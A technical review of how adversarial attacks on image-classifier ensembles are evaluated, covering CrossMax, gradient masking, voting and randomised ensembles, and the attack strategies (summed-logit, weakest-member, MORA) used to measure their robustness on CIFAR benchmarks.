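In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble that combines its members by a rule much like a vote, and reported robust accuracy that rivalled that of the best adversarially trained networks. Three months later, in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) showed that most of this robustness was not real. Gradient attacks on the defence itself had failed, but attacks on a copy that averages the members' logits succeeded. Attacking this copy is the summed-logit attack, apart from the division by $n$.

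### Noisy copies and intermediate layers

The defence makes four versions of each 32 by 32 pixel image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and enlarges it back to full size. The network receives all four as a single input with twelve colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which makes constant small movements, so the brain never classifies a single still picture.

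The ensemble's members all come from one network, a ResNet152. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each intermediate layer, so every layer, not just the last, gives its own logits. They call the result a *self-ensemble*.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere uses an ensemble of layers because of an experiment on a ResNet152 without the noisy copies. When the last layer was attacked at 8/255, most of the earlier layers still predicted the original class. Attacks on early layers left the middle and late layers mostly unaffected. But each attack targeted a single layer, so the experiment does not show how the layers respond to an attacker who targets all of them together.

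### CrossMax step by step

Fort and Lakshminarayanan rejected the usual average of logits because a single member with an extreme logit can decide it. Their replacement, CrossMax, has three steps:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit. Its favourite class now has 0 and the rest are negative.
2. From each class's values, subtract the highest value that any member gives that class.
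3. Score each class by the median of its values across the members, or by the $k$-th highest value. The class with the highest score wins.

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" uses the median for members of similar quality and the $k$-th highest value for self-ensembles, whose early layers are less accurate than later ones.

In the following example, two members favour cat, the true class, and a third is extremely confident in dog. Each cell lists the values for cat, dog and frog in that order.

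| Member | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −3 |
| B | 4, 1, 2 | 0, −3, −2 | 0, −3, 0 |
| C | 0, 12, 3 | −12, 0, −9 | −12, 0, −7 |
| Combined | Sum: 9, 16, 5 | | Median: 0, −2, −3 |

Summing the logits gives dog, while CrossMax and the majority vote both give cat. If member C's logit for dog rises from 12 to 100, dog's summed logit rises by 88, but all three CrossMax scores stay the same.

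The resemblance to a vote is close. Write $a_{i,c}$ for the value that member $i$ gives class $c$ after step 1. Step 2 subtracts the same number from all of a class's values, so the final score is

$$Y_c = \mathrm{median}_i\, a_{i,c} - \max_i a_{i,c}.$$

A class's score is its median minus its maximum, so it can never be above 0. If more than half of the members favour a class, more than half of its values are 0, so its median and maximum are both 0 and it gets the highest possible score. Another class can match that score only if more than half of its values are exactly equal, which practically never happens with real logits. CrossMax with a median therefore gives the same answer as the majority vote whenever one class has an outright majority.

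When a class's score is its $k$-th highest value across the layers, any class that at least $k$ layers favour scores 0. For $k=3$, one or two very confident layers cannot bring a class to 0 by themselves. But if three layers favour one class and three favour another, both classes score exactly 0, and the published rule does not specify which wins.

### The claimed accuracies

The strongest version of the defence uses CrossMax again to combine three separately trained self-ensembles. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it at 8/255 with the AutoAttack variant for defences that use randomness. Some versions also had light adversarial training, in which each training image received a single gradient step.

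| Dataset | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy | Best earlier defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 90.20% | 71.88% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Light | 87.00% | 78.13% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 67.71% | 48.16% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Light | 61.17% | 51.28% | 42.67% |

On CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, the network with multi-resolution inputs scored 41.44% by itself. The self-ensemble raised this to 53.12%, and combining three self-ensembles raised it to 71.88%.

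These figures were uncertain even before anyone designed a better attack. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the standard error was nearly four percentage points, about the size of the claimed lead over the best earlier defence. In the same results, the CIFAR-100 version without adversarial training had an accuracy of 40.63% after the first of AutoAttack's two attacks and 37.32% after the second, which is below the earlier record.

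The headline figure of 48.16% probably comes from running the finished images through the network again with new random noise, since the paper describes adversarial accuracy that way. This avoids counting an error caused by one unlucky noise sample as a successful attack, but it is fair only if the attack was designed to find changes that work under most noise.

### The case against gradient masking

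Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave two main reasons to believe that the robustness was real. The first was that attacks on their models produced changes that people could interpret. An attack on a picture of a pear, with "apple" as the target, added an edge that divided the pear into two apples, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence may have been even more convincing than the defence's resistance to strong attacks.

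The pear attack could change colour values by up to 128/255, sixteen times the 8/255 limit in the robustness tests. The attack shows that the gradient carries meaningful information over large distances, but a network with such gradients can still have adversarial examples within 8/255 that its gradients do not lead to.

The second reason was an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a self-ensemble for CIFAR-100 with light adversarial training and replaced the final ranking step, which here took the second-highest value, with a mean.

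| Subtractions used | Second-highest value | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.88% | 40.62% |
| Step 1 only | 46.88% | 48.44% |
| Step 2 only | 1.56% | 0.00% |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Step 1, then step 2 (CrossMax) | 57.81% | 39.06% |

They argued that if the ranking step had been masking gradients, removing it would have caused a critical loss of robustness. Without the step, robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06% but did not collapse.

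This is weak evidence, because every version in the table still has the noisy copies. If the noise weakens the attack, it inflates the figures for the mean as well. The measurements are also imprecise. Step 1 subtracts the same number from all of a member's logits, which shifts every class's mean equally and cannot change the predicted class. The first two rows of the mean column therefore describe the same classifier, but their robust accuracies differ by almost eight points.

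Ensemble Everything Everywhere also reports an attack at 4/255 on an ensemble of ten ordinary ResNet18 networks, each easy to fool on its own. Robust accuracy was 4% without the two subtractions and 22% with them. This result looks suspicious in hindsight because, as EMPIR showed, voting among weak networks can look much more robust than it is when the attack follows a poor gradient.

### The re-evaluation

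Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on 100 images with ten runs, using $k=3$ in CrossMax. They found signs of gradient masking in the loss surface (how the loss changes with the image). Optimising the image directly against the full defence did not work well.

They then copied the defence, replacing CrossMax with a plain mean, created adversarial examples for the copy, and tested them on the original. Standard PGD, with gradients averaged over the defence's randomness, reduced robust accuracy to about 20 to 30%. Further attack techniques reduced it to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

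| Dataset | Highest claim without adversarial training | After the strongest attack by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.88% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.16% | 13.6% |

Switching to the mean and averaging over the noise accounted for most of the reduction, and the later techniques removed between 6 and 19 points more. The size of the drop is approximate, because the final figures come from 100 images and have a standard error of about three points, and because the two columns describe different versions of the defence. Zhang and colleagues attacked a smaller demonstration model that Fort had published as a notebook.

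The transfer attack's success is strong evidence of gradient masking. An attacker who can use the full defence has at least as much information as one who uses only the copy, so a direct attack should do at least as well. If it does worse, the cause is probably its gradients.

### Why the mean was a better target

The formula for CrossMax explains much of the difficulty. As long as a majority of members favour the true class, that class's score is exactly 0, and small changes to the image don't change it. The attacker therefore gets no gradient from the true class, just as with a vote, and can raise the loss only by raising the scores of the wrong classes.

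A wrong class's score is its median value across the members minus its highest value, so the attacker can raise the score by lowering the highest value, which reduces one member's support for that class. The score measures how closely the members' values for a class agree, even if those values are all low.

Suppose three members all favour cat, and compare two images by the members' values after step 1.

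| | Image P | Image Q |
|---|---|---|
| Values for dog | −10, −10.1, −10.2 | −0.1, −1, −3 |
| Values for frog | −10, −10.1, −10.2 | −5, −8, −9 |
| CrossMax scores for cat, dog, frog | 0, −0.1, −0.1 | 0, −0.9, −3 |
| Loss on CrossMax | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Loss on the mean | 0.0001 | 0.23 |

Image Q is much closer to breaking the ensemble, since one member is 0.1 away from choosing dog and another is 1 away. On image P, no member is within 10 of changing its answer. Yet the CrossMax loss is higher on P, so an attacker maximising it would prefer P. At image Q, the gradient of dog's score raises the second member's preference for dog but lowers that of the first, which was about to switch. The mean ranks the two images correctly, and its gradient pushes all three members towards dog.

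The same problem arises with the $k$-th highest value for any $k$ above 1, because step 2 still subtracts the highest. The ranking can also change as the image changes, so that different members determine a score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker, but it also lets the gradient jump from one step to the next. The random noise adds further variation, which averaging reduces.

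When an attack on the mean makes most members favour the same wrong class, CrossMax with a median chooses that class too. With $k=3$, the wrong class reaches the maximum score if only three layers favour it, but it ties with the true class unless fewer than three layers favour the true class.

The layers of one network evidently share enough weaknesses for a joint attack to make progress, although attacks on single layers had suggested otherwise. In the 120-degree example, by contrast, the members' gradients cancel.

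### The error in the first attack

The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* incorrectly reported robust accuracy close to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error to the way the attack ran PGD in several rounds. Each round limited its changes to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The changes added up to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. With the default 20 rounds, they could reach 160/255, enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

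Fort reported the error in December 2024, and Zhang confirmed it. Tramèr, the senior author, apologised on Bluesky (2024) but maintained that the transfer attack still showed significant gradient masking and that robust accuracy was "at most in the 15% range". The corrected figures, published in February 2025, were 10.9% and 13.6%, which supported his claim. An evaluator can catch this kind of error by comparing every finished image with the original before counting it as a success.

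Fort also attacked a stronger self-ensemble that used all 54 layers in the design, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with perturbations kept within the correct limit. The larger model may well be more robust than the demonstration version, but the figure is an upper bound from one attack, and if it is close to 20%, it is less than half of the original claim. ETH-DISCO's independent retraining, *self ensembling resnet152*, comes with training settings but no accuracy under attack, so it does not help settle the question.

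Fort also disputes what should count as a successful attack. In a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed two images that had fooled the defence, one changed from house to road and the other from sea to mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong answer as the model. If a change within 8/255 alters what people see, it seems unfair to count the model's answer as a mistake. Fort writes that this happened "not infrequently", but two images and a restricted list of answers cannot show how often. Finding out would require showing people a random sample of the successful attacks alongside the unaltered images and letting them choose from all 100 classes.

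## Experiments on voting ensembles

Devvrit and colleagues tested the summed-logit attack on CIFAR-10, against voting ensembles of three adversarially trained networks. With AutoAttack as the underlying attack, it overstated the vote's robust accuracy by at least four percentage points when the three members were similar, and by almost nine for one mixed ensemble.

### One member outweighs two

The main example combines three kinds of adversarially trained network. The PGD network is trained with the original method of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES trains on a clean-accuracy term plus a robustness term with an adjustable weight, $\beta$. MART modifies TRADES to account for whether the network classifies each training image correctly. Under AutoAttack, the three networks individually kept 46.9%, 54.1% and 54.9% accuracy.

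Devvrit and colleagues first tested ensembles that classify by summed logits. Under attack, three TRADES networks kept 56.4% accuracy and three MART networks kept 55.7%. An ensemble of one PGD, one TRADES and one MART network kept only 51.9%, less than TRADES or MART alone. On the images from this attack, the PGD network was right 48.8% of the time, MART 66.8% and TRADES 65.5%. Only one member misclassified most of the successful images, and the PGD network's logits had pulled the total to the wrong class. Its logits may have been larger than the others', which can be enough for one member to control the sum, but the paper does not report their sizes.

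Given these three separate accuracies, the vote could have been right on anywhere from 41% to 91% of the images, depending on how the members' mistakes overlap. A later test in the same paper measured the vote directly. The vote of a PGD, a MART and a TRADES network was still right on 65.2% of the images after AutoAttack on their summed logits.

### Three other ways to attack a vote

Because of the disagreement, they switched to majority voting and designed three attacks for it. Each can use any standard attack internally.

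The *weakest-member attack* concentrates on one network at a time:

1. Run every member on the current image. If the vote is already wrong, stop.
2. Among the members that are still right, find the one that gives the true class the lowest probability.
3. Take one small attack step against that member alone.
4. Project the image back into the allowed box and return to step 1.

This attack succeeds on the 120-degree example, where the summed-logit attack never moves. It first pushes member 1's margin just below zero, which raises the other two margins to 1.5, and then targets member 2. Each step against member 2 raises member 1's margin by half as much as it lowers member 2's, so member 1 soon classifies the input correctly again and the attack returns to it. Alternating between the two brings both margins to zero at a distance of 2 from the clean input. The vote changes slightly beyond that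 point, still within the limit of 2.1.

Targeting the weakest correct member can also trap the attack. Suppose the margins are again $1+t$, $1+t$ and $1-3t$, so that the vote changes only when $t$ falls below −1. If $t$ starts positive, the third member is the weakest, and the attack raises $t$ until it fools that member at $t = 1/3$. The other two are then the weakest correct members, so the attack lowers $t$, the third member recovers, and the cycle repeats. If $t$ starts negative, the attack lowers it steadily past −1 and changes the vote. Random restarts can therefore help a great deal.

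The *objective-summed attack* sums a loss computed separately for each member. Devvrit and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner loss, whose standard form, with their settings, is the same as the reverse hinge loss described earlier. Summed over the members, this loss has no gradient in the 120-degree example while all three members are right.

The *majority attack* applies the same summed loss to one possible majority at a time. In the 120-degree example, attacking members 1 and 2 without member 3 leads directly to the breaking point. For odd $n$, the number of smallest majorities is

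$$\binom{n}{(n+1)/2},$$

which is 3 for three members, 10 for five, 35 for seven, 126 for nine and 462 for eleven. For each step taken on all the majorities, the attacker computes twice as many member gradients as the summed-logit attack needs with three members, and 252 times as many with eleven. The weakest-member attack needs only one gradient per step, whatever the number of members.

### Results with standard attacks

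The first round of tests used a perturbation limit of 0.03. PGD took 150 steps of 0.007, and FAB took 25 steps. The table shows the vote's robust accuracy in percent.

| Members | Summed-logit PGD | Summed-logit FAB | Summed Carlini–Wagner loss | Weakest-member PGD | Weakest-member FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 TRADES | 57.18 | 70.10 | 58.60 | 58.88 | 57.14 |
| 3 MART | 57.40 | 69.17 | 57.77 | 60.93 | 57.00 |
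| 3 PGD | 55.10 | 70.37 | 56.56 | 54.15 | 55.67 |
| 2 TRADES, 1 MART | 57.74 | 70.30 | 59.33 | 61.78 | 58.39 |
| 2 MART, 1 TRADES | 58.22 | 69.69 | 59.17 | 61.44 | 57.47 |
| 2 TRADES, 1 PGD | 62.82 | 76.92 | 60.46 | 59.80 | 58.20 |
| 2 MART, 1 PGD | 65.28 | 76.79 | 61.00 | 61.79 | 57.69 |
| 1 of each | 63.18 | 77.05 | 61.26 | 63.29 | 59.63 |

Summed-logit PGD is within one point of the best attack in the first five rows and between 3.6 and 7.6 points behind it in the last three. It does badly only when a PGD-trained network is combined with networks of another kind. A difference in the members' training is not enough to cause the gap, because mixtures of TRADES and MART are among the first five rows.

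Devvrit and colleagues attribute the robustness of mixed ensembles to diverse decision boundaries. To measure diversity, they attacked pairs of networks separately and averaged the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.49 for two TRADES networks, 0.37 for TRADES with MART, and 0.20 for TRADES with PGD. However, two PGD networks scored 0.24, almost as low as TRADES with PGD, and summed-logit PGD still nearly matched the best attack on an ensemble of three PGD networks. Diverse directions alone therefore do not explain the attack's failure on mixed ensembles, and a single member that outweighs the others fits the results better.

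They also varied $\beta$ within ensembles of three TRADES networks and interpreted the results as a consistent gain from diversity. Replacing one network with a version trained at a lower $\beta$ gave 56.9% to 57.6%, compared with 57.1% for the original three. These differences are about the size of the sampling error on 10,000 test images.

### Why FAB stops too early

Summed-logit FAB leaves accuracy at 69 to 77%, although FAB is among the best attacks when aimed at the weakest member. The paper does not explain the difference, but it may arise because FAB looks for the smallest successful change and so tends to finish just past the boundary of the classifier it attacks. With summed logits, that is the boundary of the sum, where the vote may still be correct.

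For example, suppose three margins are $2-t$, $2-t$ and $0.5-3t$. The sum reaches zero at $t = 0.9$, where the margins are 1.1, 1.1 and −2.2 and the vote is still correct, two to one. A minimum-distance attack stops there. PGD keeps raising the loss up to the edge of the box, so it makes the vote wrong if the limit allows $t$ to exceed 2.

### Results with stronger attacks

Devvrit and colleagues then attacked three of the ensembles with more powerful methods. Their "AutoAttack" contains only the two Auto-PGD attacks, with extra restarts, because adding FAB and Square Attack broke just one more image in a sample of 1,000. They also ran RayS, which searches for adversarial examples using only the predicted class, on about 2,500 images.

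| Attack on the vote | 3 TRADES | 2 TRADES, 1 PGD | PGD, MART, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-logit AutoAttack | 58.85% | 64.95% | 65.22% |
| Weakest-member AutoAttack | 54.90% | 56.03% | 57.32% |
| Weakest-member FAB, stronger settings | 56.62% | 57.54% | 59.03% |
| Weakest-member Brendel–Bethge | 56.90% | 57.56% | 58.68% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss on pairs of members | 58.28% | 58.83% | 60.59% |
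| RayS | 62.60% | 61.60% | 62.57% |

RayS, which uses no gradients, beat summed-logit AutoAttack on the two mixed ensembles. This is a common sign of gradient masking, and the surrogate is the likely cause here. Weakest-member AutoAttack beat RayS on all three ensembles.

AutoAttack on the summed logits was also weaker than plain PGD on the same sum. On the ensemble with one network of each kind, it left 65.2% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for PGD. AutoAttack is normally stronger, but it stops attacking an image once the target classifier misclassifies it. When the target is the summed-logit surrogate, AutoAttack therefore abandons images that fool the surrogate but not the vote, while PGD continues for all its steps. This explanation is an inference, but it suggests that evaluators who run AutoAttack on a surrogate should use the vote to decide which images still need attacking.

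With PGD as the engine, the weakest-member strategy did worse than summed logits on most ensembles and equally well on the ensemble with one network of each kind. One possible reason is that PGD's steps of 0.007 are almost a quarter of the limit, which makes it hard to alternate between members without undoing earlier progress. Auto-PGD, by contrast, reduces its step size as it goes.

The majority attack tries every pair of models in an ensemble of three, so it should have been close to exhaustive. However, Devvrit and colleagues attacked each pair on the whole test set and reported the lowest of the three accuracies. An attacker can choose a different pair for each image, so an image should count as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds. Accuracy measured this way could be much lower than the 60.59% in the table.

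### Does voting add robustness?

The paper uses weakest-member AutoAttack to test all 35 three-network ensembles from a pool of seven kinds of network. Its headline figure is 59.8% robust accuracy for a vote among a PGD network, a TRADES-AWP network (training also perturbs its weights), and a network that combines PGD training with hypersphere embedding. TRADES-AWP alone had 57.6% robust accuracy, so voting appeared to add 2.2 points. Without TRADES-AWP in the pool, the best ensemble reached 59.2%, which was 4.3 points more than its strongest member.

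These gains are differences between two upper bounds, and the bound for the vote is probably looser. AutoAttack attacks a single network directly and is usually close to the best known attack. The attack on the vote is a greedy approximation that can get trapped, so it probably misses more adversarial examples. Better attacks had already reduced the apparent gain within the paper. Between the first and second rounds of tests, the advantage of three TRADES networks over one fell from 3.1 points to 0.8, and the advantage of one network of each kind over MART fell from 4.8 to 2.5.

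The majority attack's scoring problem affects the whole comparison. In the first round, the column for accuracy against the best attack gives the lowest accuracy among the five attacks, rather than combining them image by image as AutoAttack does. Attacks that work in different ways usually break somewhat different images, so a combined score would probably be lower. If other attacks broke 2.3% of the test images that weakest-member AutoAttack missed, the headline ensemble would have no advantage over TRADES-AWP's measured 57.6%.

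The paper's introduction states the perturbation limit as 8/255, but the attack settings give 0.03, which is about 4% smaller and makes the ensemble look slightly more robust. The ensemble breaks three-way ties by choosing a member at random, and the weakest-member attack stops at the first wrong answer. It may therefore count some chance errors as successes, which would make the ensemble look less robust. Neither effect seems large enough to settle whether voting makes these networks more robust, and the experiments leave that question open.

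The gain is also modest compared with later progress. In 2020, the best public model without extra training data reached 56.17%, and every method above 59% used extra unlabelled images. By 2024, the best earlier defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan cited had reached 73.71%.

### One member's gradient dominates

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, found a related problem in attacks that average the members' loss gradients instead of their logits. Their voting ensembles combined ResNet18 networks that took input images at different precisions, typically one at full precision, one at two bits per colour value and one at a single bit.

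PGD averages the members' gradients and then takes the sign for each colour value. If one member's gradients are much larger than the others', they determine nearly all of the signs, which Ravikumar and colleagues call *gradient domination*. In an example image, the signs of the average gradient were almost identical to those of the full-precision network, so the attack was mostly targeting the member that was by far the easiest of the three to fool.

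Their remedy takes each member's signs first and then averages them:

$$D = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_i\big)\Big).$$

For example, if three members have gradients of 0.9, −0.1 and −0.2 for one colour value, the ordinary average is positive, but the new rule moves the value down because two of the three signs are negative. With an odd number of members and no zero gradients, the rule is a majority vote on which way to move each colour value.

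At a limit of 0.01, averaging signs succeeded up to 1.56 times as often as averaging gradients, without extra computation. The difference almost disappeared at a limit of around 0.03. These members had no adversarial training, so the larger limit was probably enough for even an inefficient attack to succeed.

A stricter version changed only the colour values where every member agreed on the sign. It became less effective as ensembles grew. If the signs were independent, three members would agree on a quarter of the values and five on only a sixteenth.

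Averaging signs also protects the attacker from differences in logit scale, as long as the softmax does not saturate. Multiplying one member's logits by 1,000 would greatly enlarge its gradient, but with two classes it would leave the signs unchanged. But the method does not exclude members that are already wrong, and it cannot help in the 120-degree example, where the gradients have equal lengths and still cancel.

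Using the stronger attack, Ravikumar and colleagues reported that the vote was 1.30 times as robust as the one-bit network, 1.36 times as robust as the two-bit network and 8.43 times as robust as the full-precision network. The first ratio is the one that matters for deciding whether to build the ensemble, and it again depends on the attack working as well against the vote as against a single network.

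### Reweighting members during the attack

The weakest-member attack gives all the weight to one member of the ensemble, while a plain sum weights them all equally. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) adjusts the weights at every step. Each member's weight is the rate at which the ensemble's margin would change with that member's margin, or zero if the member is already wrong.

A vote has no such rate, so they first replace it with the softened vote described earlier, at a temperature of $\tau = 0.1$. For a member that is still right, the weight is

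$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{n\tau}\,s_r\,(1 + s_y - s_r), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(z_i/\tau),$$

where $r$ is the member's highest-scoring wrong class. With two classes, this equals $2s_ys_r/(n\tau)$, which is largest when the member is close to changing its answer. If three members have margins of −5, 0.5 and 3, practically all the weight goes to the member at 0.5.

The attack then computes cross-entropy on a blend of two sets of scores:

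$$\beta\, N\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i z_i\Big) + (1-\beta)\,N(z_E).$$

Here $z_E$ is the ensemble's output, softened if it is a vote, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two parts. $N$ divides the scores by the current gap between the true class and the highest-scoring other class, which counters softmax saturation. The attack treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, so the first part is a summed-logit attack with weights that change from step to step.

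Because the temperature is low, a correct member with a margin above about 10 receives a weight so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. If every member is correct by that much, both parts of the blend may lose their gradient.

Yu and colleagues tested MORA on four defences that train their members to share few weaknesses. ADP is the diversity-trained ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues broke. DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples made from the others. GAL penalises members whose gradients point the same way, and TRS does the same and also makes their losses smoother. All four defences originally averaged their members' probabilities, but Yu and colleagues also tested the same kinds of networks with votes and with averaged logits.

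The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The first four rows use a limit of 0.01, and the last two use 0.03. "MORA" includes an extra run against each of the nine wrong classes, for about 1,400 steps in total.

| Ensemble | Vote: PGD | Vote: AutoAttack | Vote: MORA | Logits: PGD | Logits: AutoAttack | Logits: MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 8 members | 12.53 | 9.21 | 1.65 | 3.57 | 2.05 | 1.93 |
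| DVERGE, 8 members | 53.72 | 50.04 | 46.10 | 60.95 | 60.52 | 60.49 |
| GAL, 8 members | 49.56 | 31.39 | 20.16 | 53.67 | 30.89 | 30.66 |
| TRS, 8 members | 14.57 | 11.85 | 10.69 | 19.20 | 18.27 | 18.17 |
| Adversarially trained DVERGE, 3 members | 55.35 | 39.97 | 38.24 | 44.69 | 42.70 | 42.63 |
| Adversarially trained DVERGE, 8 members | 37.16 | 35.54 | 34.03 | 40.33 | 39.50 | 39.43 |

When the ensemble averages logits, AutoAttack attacks the real decision rule and is at most 0.3 points behind MORA in these rows. When the ensemble votes, the gap is between 1.2 and 11.2 points. Only the combination rule differs between the two halves of each row, so the larger gap most likely comes from approximating the vote. But PGD and AutoAttack appear to have attacked the softened vote, not the summed logits, so the table shows that a softened vote at a low temperature can be a poor surrogate, but not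 how summed logits would have done on the same networks.

A weak attack can also reverse a comparison between defences. With the three adversarially trained DVERGE networks, voting looks 10.7 points more robust than averaging logits under PGD but is 4.4 points less robust under MORA. Voting was also less robust than averaging logits under MORA in ten of the twelve ensembles without adversarial training.

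Devvrit and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their vote among PGD, MART and TRADES networks kept 57.3% accuracy, while the summed logits kept 51.9%. Both results may be correct. The members of Devvrit's ensemble came from different training methods, and one of them outweighed the rest. The members in the MORA tests share an architecture and a training method, so their logits are probably on more similar scales, and averaging them can use information that a vote discards. MORA's main tests do not include the ensembles from the earlier paper, so a stronger attack might remove the vote's advantage there too.

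As the adversarially trained DVERGE ensemble grew from three members to eight, the vote's clean accuracy rose from 83.7% to 86.5%, but its robust accuracy under MORA fell from 38.2% to 34.0%.

Yu and colleagues also counted how many members were wrong when an attack succeeded. When the logits of eight networks were averaged, fooling two networks was often enough. Those images would not fool a vote among the same eight networks, so counting them as successes against the vote would be a mistake. Devvrit and colleagues encountered this error with three members.

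### How recent ensembles test themselves

Two defences from 2026 show how far researchers have applied these lessons. Neither uses a majority vote to make the predictions under attack, so neither needs a surrogate for one, but their evaluations have other gaps.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, combine five networks trained with different amounts of random noise. The defence first adds fresh noise to each input. It then combines the networks' probabilities using either a weighted average that favours networks with higher certified accuracy or the *geometric median*, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the networks' own. Sadig and colleagues call both methods voting mechanisms, but an ordinary majority vote appears only in their certified results.

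The experiments used three attacks from AutoAttack: the two Auto-PGD attacks and FAB. Each attack targeted one network at a time, and the resulting images were then tested on the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation limit of 0.03, they fooled the ensemble 46.0% of the time with the weighted average and 48.3% with the geometric median. The success rate against a single network with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, was 96.6%. This rate is not comparable with the ensemble's rates, because the single network was attacked directly, while the ensemble faced only images made for one of its members.

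An attacker with full access would target all five networks together. The weighted average has an ordinary gradient, and an attacker could replace the geometric median with a mean, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax. Sadig and colleagues do not report such a joint attack, nor one that averages gradients over the noise. Their tests could therefore miss changes that fool the combination but are not the best attack on a single member. This gap matters more because they added the noise partly to obscure gradients. Devvrit and colleagues also tested ensembles on images made for single members, but only as a low-compute way to rank candidates before attacking the ensembles themselves.

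CEAR's certificates do not depend on any attack. They apply to a smoothed version of the ensemble, which classifies many copies of the image with much stronger noise, and they cover every change up to a given L2 size. Changing each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.03 moves the image an L2 distance of at most about 1.66, so a certificate at radius 1.75 covers all such changes. The best certified accuracy at that radius is 10%, and the majority-vote versions reach 6% and 7%.

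*E-SMAD* averages the logits of three student networks that learn from a common teacher, so the summed-logit attack has no approximation error. The evaluation used FGSM, ten steps of BIM, ten steps of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but not AutoAttack. The first three had a limit of 0.1. The students learned from the teacher's outputs at several temperatures, and higher temperatures appeared to make the defence much stronger on CIFAR-10:

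| Students' temperatures | FGSM success | BIM success | PGD success | Carlini–Wagner success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 | 87.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 to 19 | 63.3% | 69.9% | 94.9% | 100% |
| 20 to 29 | 34.9% | 40.5% | 88.7% | 100% |

BIM and PGD used the same limit, step size and number of steps, so the main difference is that BIM starts from the clean image. The 48-point gap between them at the highest temperatures suggests that gradients are close to useless near the clean image, probably because the softmax saturates. Training at a high temperature can produce large logits, which leave almost no gradient for an attack that uses an ordinary softmax. The Carlini–Wagner attack compares logits directly, which would explain why raising the temperature did not affect it. That attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so its 100% success rate does not mean that robust accuracy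 is zero at a limit of 0.1.

The MNIST results are similar. At the highest temperatures, PGD succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% against the teacher. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 30.9% of the time, about the same as against the teacher (30.5%). An attack without a size limit should eventually succeed on every image, so these runs were probably too weak as well.

To test whether saturation is responsible, one could divide the logits by their current gap or attack the difference between them without a softmax. More steps would also help, because ten steps of 0.01 can move a colour value by at most 0.1, while the box is 0.2 wide. The original attacks on the diversity-trained ensemble had the same restriction.

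## Experiments on randomised ensembles

A randomised ensemble answers each input with a single member drawn at random, so the attacker does not have to win a majority. If the ensemble draws member $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, the attacker tries to minimise the expected accuracy

$$A(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}[F_i(x') = y].$$

The attacker knows the probabilities but must choose one altered image before a member is drawn. Each member that the image fools lowers $A$ by that member's probability. Because $A$ changes in jumps, like a vote count, attackers have replaced it with the same kinds of smooth average.

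An attack on a random draw from an ensemble also gives an upper bound on the robust accuracy of a vote among the same members. If the attack reduces the expected accuracy of three equally likely members to $A$, an average of $3A$ members classify each image correctly. A vote that counts ties as failures needs at least two correct members, so its robust accuracy is at most $3A/2$.

### Boosted adversarial training

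*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) proposed *boosted adversarial training*, the defence that most of these experiments examine. The defender adversarially trains one network, attacks it on every training image, and then trains a second network normally on the altered images. An attack that fools the first network should therefore fail on the second. The ensemble draws the first network 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, weights that Pinot and colleagues chose by grid search.

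Under 100 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.031, the pair kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 40% and 26%. Part of the 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the choice of baseline. The pair's first member, which Pinot and colleagues selected for its accuracy under attack, scored 46% alone. The 42% matches the score of another network, which they selected for its clean accuracy, and a pair built on that network scored 52%. Adding a second member therefore raised accuracy by nine points for the first network and ten for the other.

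They also proved that a mixture of two classifiers can outperform any single deterministic one, but only against an attacker that incurs a penalty $\lambda$ for each input it alters. The first classifier's weight must lie between $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ and 1, so the second classifier's weight must approach zero as the penalty does. Standard robustness tests have no such penalty, so the theorem does not predict a gain in them.

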